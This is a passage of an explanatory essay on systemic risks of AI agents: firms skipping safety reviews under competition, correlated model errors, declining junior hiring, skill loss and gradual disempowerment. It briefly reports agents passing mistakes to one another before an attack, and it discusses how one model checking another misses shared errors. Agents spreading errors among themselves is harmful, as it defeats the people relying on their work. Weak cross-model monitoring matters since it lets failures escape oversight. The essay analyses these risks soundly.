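It only arises under certain conditions. Let *G* be the profit that a firm takes from a more careful competitor, and *L* the expected loss from skipping the review, minus whatever the firm saves by not reviewing. The firms end up in this position when

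0 < *L* < *G*

If *L* is greater than *G*, neither firm skips the review. If *L* is below zero, the review costs the firms more than it saves them, so they are better off without it, though their customers may not be. Making the firms also liable for $2 million a year of their customers' expected losses would raise *L* to $5 million, and each would then do better to review, whatever the other did.

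In Shavit and colleagues' example, the company reacts to what it believes about its competitor. This belief matters most when a firm loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. Suppose the only firm to skip the review gains $2 million instead of $4 million, while its competitor still loses $4 million. Each firm then does better to review if the other reviews (10 against 9) and to skip if the other skips (7 against 6). An outside audit might be enough to keep two careful firms careful, by showing each that the other is reviewing. In the original table an audit wouldn't help, because a firm would skip the review even if it knew its competitor was careful.

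Because breaches are rare, a careless firm could easily go years without one, and its managers may conclude that they never needed the review.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect similar pressure well beyond programming, for example in decisions about investment and suppliers. They think companies with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. They add that companies employing people must follow wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. These are arguments about incentives, with no data on how often such races occur. Some customers will pay more for careful work, which makes *G* smaller.

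### When every agent fails at once

If two firms use the same coding agent, they may share a flaw that one attacker could exploit at both. Shavit and colleagues call it a *correlated failure* when many AI systems fail at the same time or in the same way.

Their example is a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1 per cent of the time, with a few staff to handle the failures. Suppose the company gets 1,000 applications a day and one person can handle five. On an average day the chatbot fails on ten applications, which two people can handle. If the failures are independent, they will exceed 20 on fewer than one day in 500, so four people are nearly always enough. But if a fault stops the chatbot completely, the company needs 200 people. Its four staff can process 20 applications, and the other 980 applicants have to wait.

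The average failure rate gives little warning of a day when everything fails. One such day in every 1,000 working days, or about one every four years, adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average, and there is a 78 per cent chance that a year's records contain none. Shavit and colleagues point out that an employee who is worried about such a failure may find it hard to justify the cost of extra staff.

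Keeping 196 spare people would cancel most of the savings. A cheaper precaution is to have a second supplier's model ready, which should help if the first supplier's servers go down. It helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Shavit and colleagues give reasons to expect shared mistakes: developers train different models on similar data, and malicious prompts that work on one model often work on others.

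*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on three datasets, with 349, 71 and 20 models. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two related models from Meta did so 97 per cent of the time on one dataset. Models from Google and the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99 per cent of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so improving accuracy won't necessarily solve the problem.

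Asking several models and taking a vote may not help much either. If 15 models were each right 70 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a real vote among 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions:

| Method | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 15 models | 84.3% |
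| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models right | 98.4% |

When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of these options would probably mislead people too. Whatever the cause, if a company uses one model to check another, the checker will miss many of the other's mistakes.

Both papers test predictions or answers to fixed questions, not agents at work. Agents could do better, because they can look things up and test their results. They could also do worse, because they can pass mistakes on to one another, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board before the Hugging Face attack. Shared errors also affect the same people repeatedly. A borrower wrongly refused by one lender's agent would normally try another lender, but that won't help if the second lender's agent makes the same mistake.

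### Fewer first jobs

An employer that gives a junior employee's tasks to an agent saves one salary. If thousands of employers do this, people leaving college find fewer first jobs, and some years later every employer has fewer experienced people to choose from. No single employer has much reason to prevent this, since a junior employee it trains may leave for a competitor.

Shavit and colleagues expected agents to affect jobs more than earlier AI, because an agent that gathers its own context and adapts to surprises can do work that used to be too irregular to automate. Whether new work makes up for the work lost is an empirical question, because the task-based model of automation allows either outcome.

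Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a US payroll company, that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than before. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses.

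Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, but not in the same way where they mostly used it to help with tasks they still did themselves. This difference is the best evidence that AI is involved in the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline. In a separate comparison, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 18 percentage points, but it halved when they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. It was no longer statistically significant when they also allowed for interest rates and remote work. Education may be a separate cause, or it may be part of how AI has its effect, if AI is best at what people learn from books. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared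 with 13 in the ADP data.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think much of the blame belongs to remote work, which makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those people can do from home (the rank correlation is 0.77), so researchers who study only AI can easily attribute the effect of remote work to it.

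Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When analyzed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires from low-exposure to high-exposure occupations. When both were included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They don't rule out large effects of AI on employment, since they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

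When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis of payroll data, the 18-point gap narrowed only to 15 points. They also followed the other study's method as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suggest the difference comes from the data, because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. The two studies also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role. Payroll records are probably more reliable than online profiles, but the ADP sample overrepresents exposed occupations, so neither study settles the question.

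*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (OPB, 2026) quotes the economist David Deming, who points out that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. AI can't have started that decline but could have prolonged it. Occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic, and by November 2022 they were back at roughly their 2018–2019 position relative to other occupations. If young workers were only losing the gains of the boom, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years, by about another 17 points.

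Both explanations may be partly right. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that machines could then take over.

### Why unemployment hasn't jumped

If agents were already replacing new graduates on a large scale, one might expect it to show up in unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June, July and August 2026 because they thought this might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who say they want a job but are not counted in the usual measure added nearly two percentage points to the rate,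 but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

| Study | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | To June 2026 | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations | 19% below less exposed peers |
| Lambert and Schindler | 2017 to 2025 | Junior share of new hires | Lower with remote work; the link to AI mostly disappears |
| Fairlie and Wu | Summer 2026 | Unemployment of recent graduates | No significant rise |

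The first and last results are compatible. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may take one in a less exposed occupation and never count as unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in the more exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* finds that the decline comes mainly from fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, not from layoffs. Young people who take a first job that doesn't use their training may still be worse off, because it may hold them back later.

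None of the three studies separates agents from other AI. Agents can hardly explain how the gap began, because GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of only a few minutes. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure, the gap widened from 15 to 19 per cent in the year to June 2026, when agents were becoming common, but the older causes could have continued too. Their measure of automation is the closest to substitution, but its main version covers only use of Anthropic's consumer products up to early 2025, much of which was presumably ordinary chat. To find the effect of agents, researchers would need to know which tasks each employer gave to agents, and when. Until then, these figures are weak evidence either way on whether agents are taking young people's jobs.

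### Losing the skill to take over

A company that relies on people to step in when its agents fail also needs those people to stay good at the work. Suppose a loan officer used to decide 1,000 applications a year and now decides only the ten that the chatbot can't, most of them unusual. When the chatbot stops completely, the officer has to decide ordinary applications again with very little recent practice, and a new officer may never have decided one.

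Shavit and colleagues suggest that human expertise could waste away in fields where agents take over completely. They offer no evidence, but it is reasonable to expect some loss, because people learn much of their work by doing it and getting feedback. Lambert and Schindler cite field research in which female software engineers who worked near their colleagues got more feedback, and the younger ones gained the most. The research was about remote work, but a junior worker whose practice tasks go to an agent would lose some of the same feedback.

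There is more direct evidence that people check less carefully as they get used to AI. Anthropic's human testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and the radiologists with the blood-clot tool overruled it less often by the second year. But the testers may have been tired, in which case they would recover after a break, and the radiologists' tool may have improved. Neither result shows whether people became worse at doing the work themselves.

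An employer could check whether staff have kept their skills by taking the agent away from a few of them, chosen at random, for a day each month and comparing their accuracy with earlier records. The test would also give those staff some practice. But it costs money now, and much of the benefit comes only if the agents fail later, so a firm racing its competitors to adopt agents would be tempted to drop it.

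Skill can also decline before an agent can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *anticipatory disinvestment* for when students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Fewer people then learn those skills, which makes replacement more likely.

Whether it is worth handing a task to an agent depends partly on how many mistakes a person would make. An employer could therefore switch to an agent because people had got worse at the work, even if the agent had not improved.

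### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry from particular skills to people's place in society. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and that AI could gradually remove this need. They make six main claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line both through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't function without human work and thought.
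3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people would.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. A rich company, for instance, can use its money to change the law.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to support itself.

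The argument applies even if every agent does exactly what its principal asks, because companies could still use agents to keep up with competitors that do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this outcome.

Governments are the clearest example Kulveit and colleagues give. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army, so it has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. The paper compares a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from something like oil and depends less on its people. If machines also did police work, such a state would have less to fear from protests.

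People could lose economic influence while getting richer. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US GDP. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while this share falls to 14 per cent. People would then spend twice as much as before, but their choices would direct a much smaller share of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In the *absolute* version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

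Much of the argument depends on the third claim, which is open to doubt. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a lot of political influence in many democracies because they vote. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one while earning a lot from it. These cases suggest that strong institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that pensioners and countries like Norway still rely on many people who work, and that nobody has seen a state that needs almost no one.

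Kulveit and colleagues reply to several objections, including that new technology has usually made people better off. They agree, but say that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, while AI might take over those too. That depends on how capable AI becomes. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index still fails more than four fifths of its projects, so AI is not yet capable enough.

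Another objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that growth could hide the problem, and that companies which profit from replacing people would use their wealth to influence voters and governments. Coordination could be hard for these reasons, but it could still succeed. Many countries passed labour laws and pollution limits even though companies had strong reasons to resist them.

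States, markets and culture may not keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence between them can work in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. They also think the same incentives to replace people would affect all three systems at once, so none would be a dependable check on the others. Using one model to check another has a similar problem.

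*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, which a society in serious disorder might not be able to keep supplying. Progress could then stall before people became unnecessary. This makes a smooth path to permanent disempowerment less likely, though social breakdown would not be a good outcome either.

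A long, steep fall in labour's share of income would be an early sign that the economy was coming to depend less on people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, that share has stayed at around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, through many earlier waves of automation. A fall wouldn't show that people had lost political influence. Researchers would have to measure that separately, for example by checking whether governments still changed their policies when most voters wanted them to.
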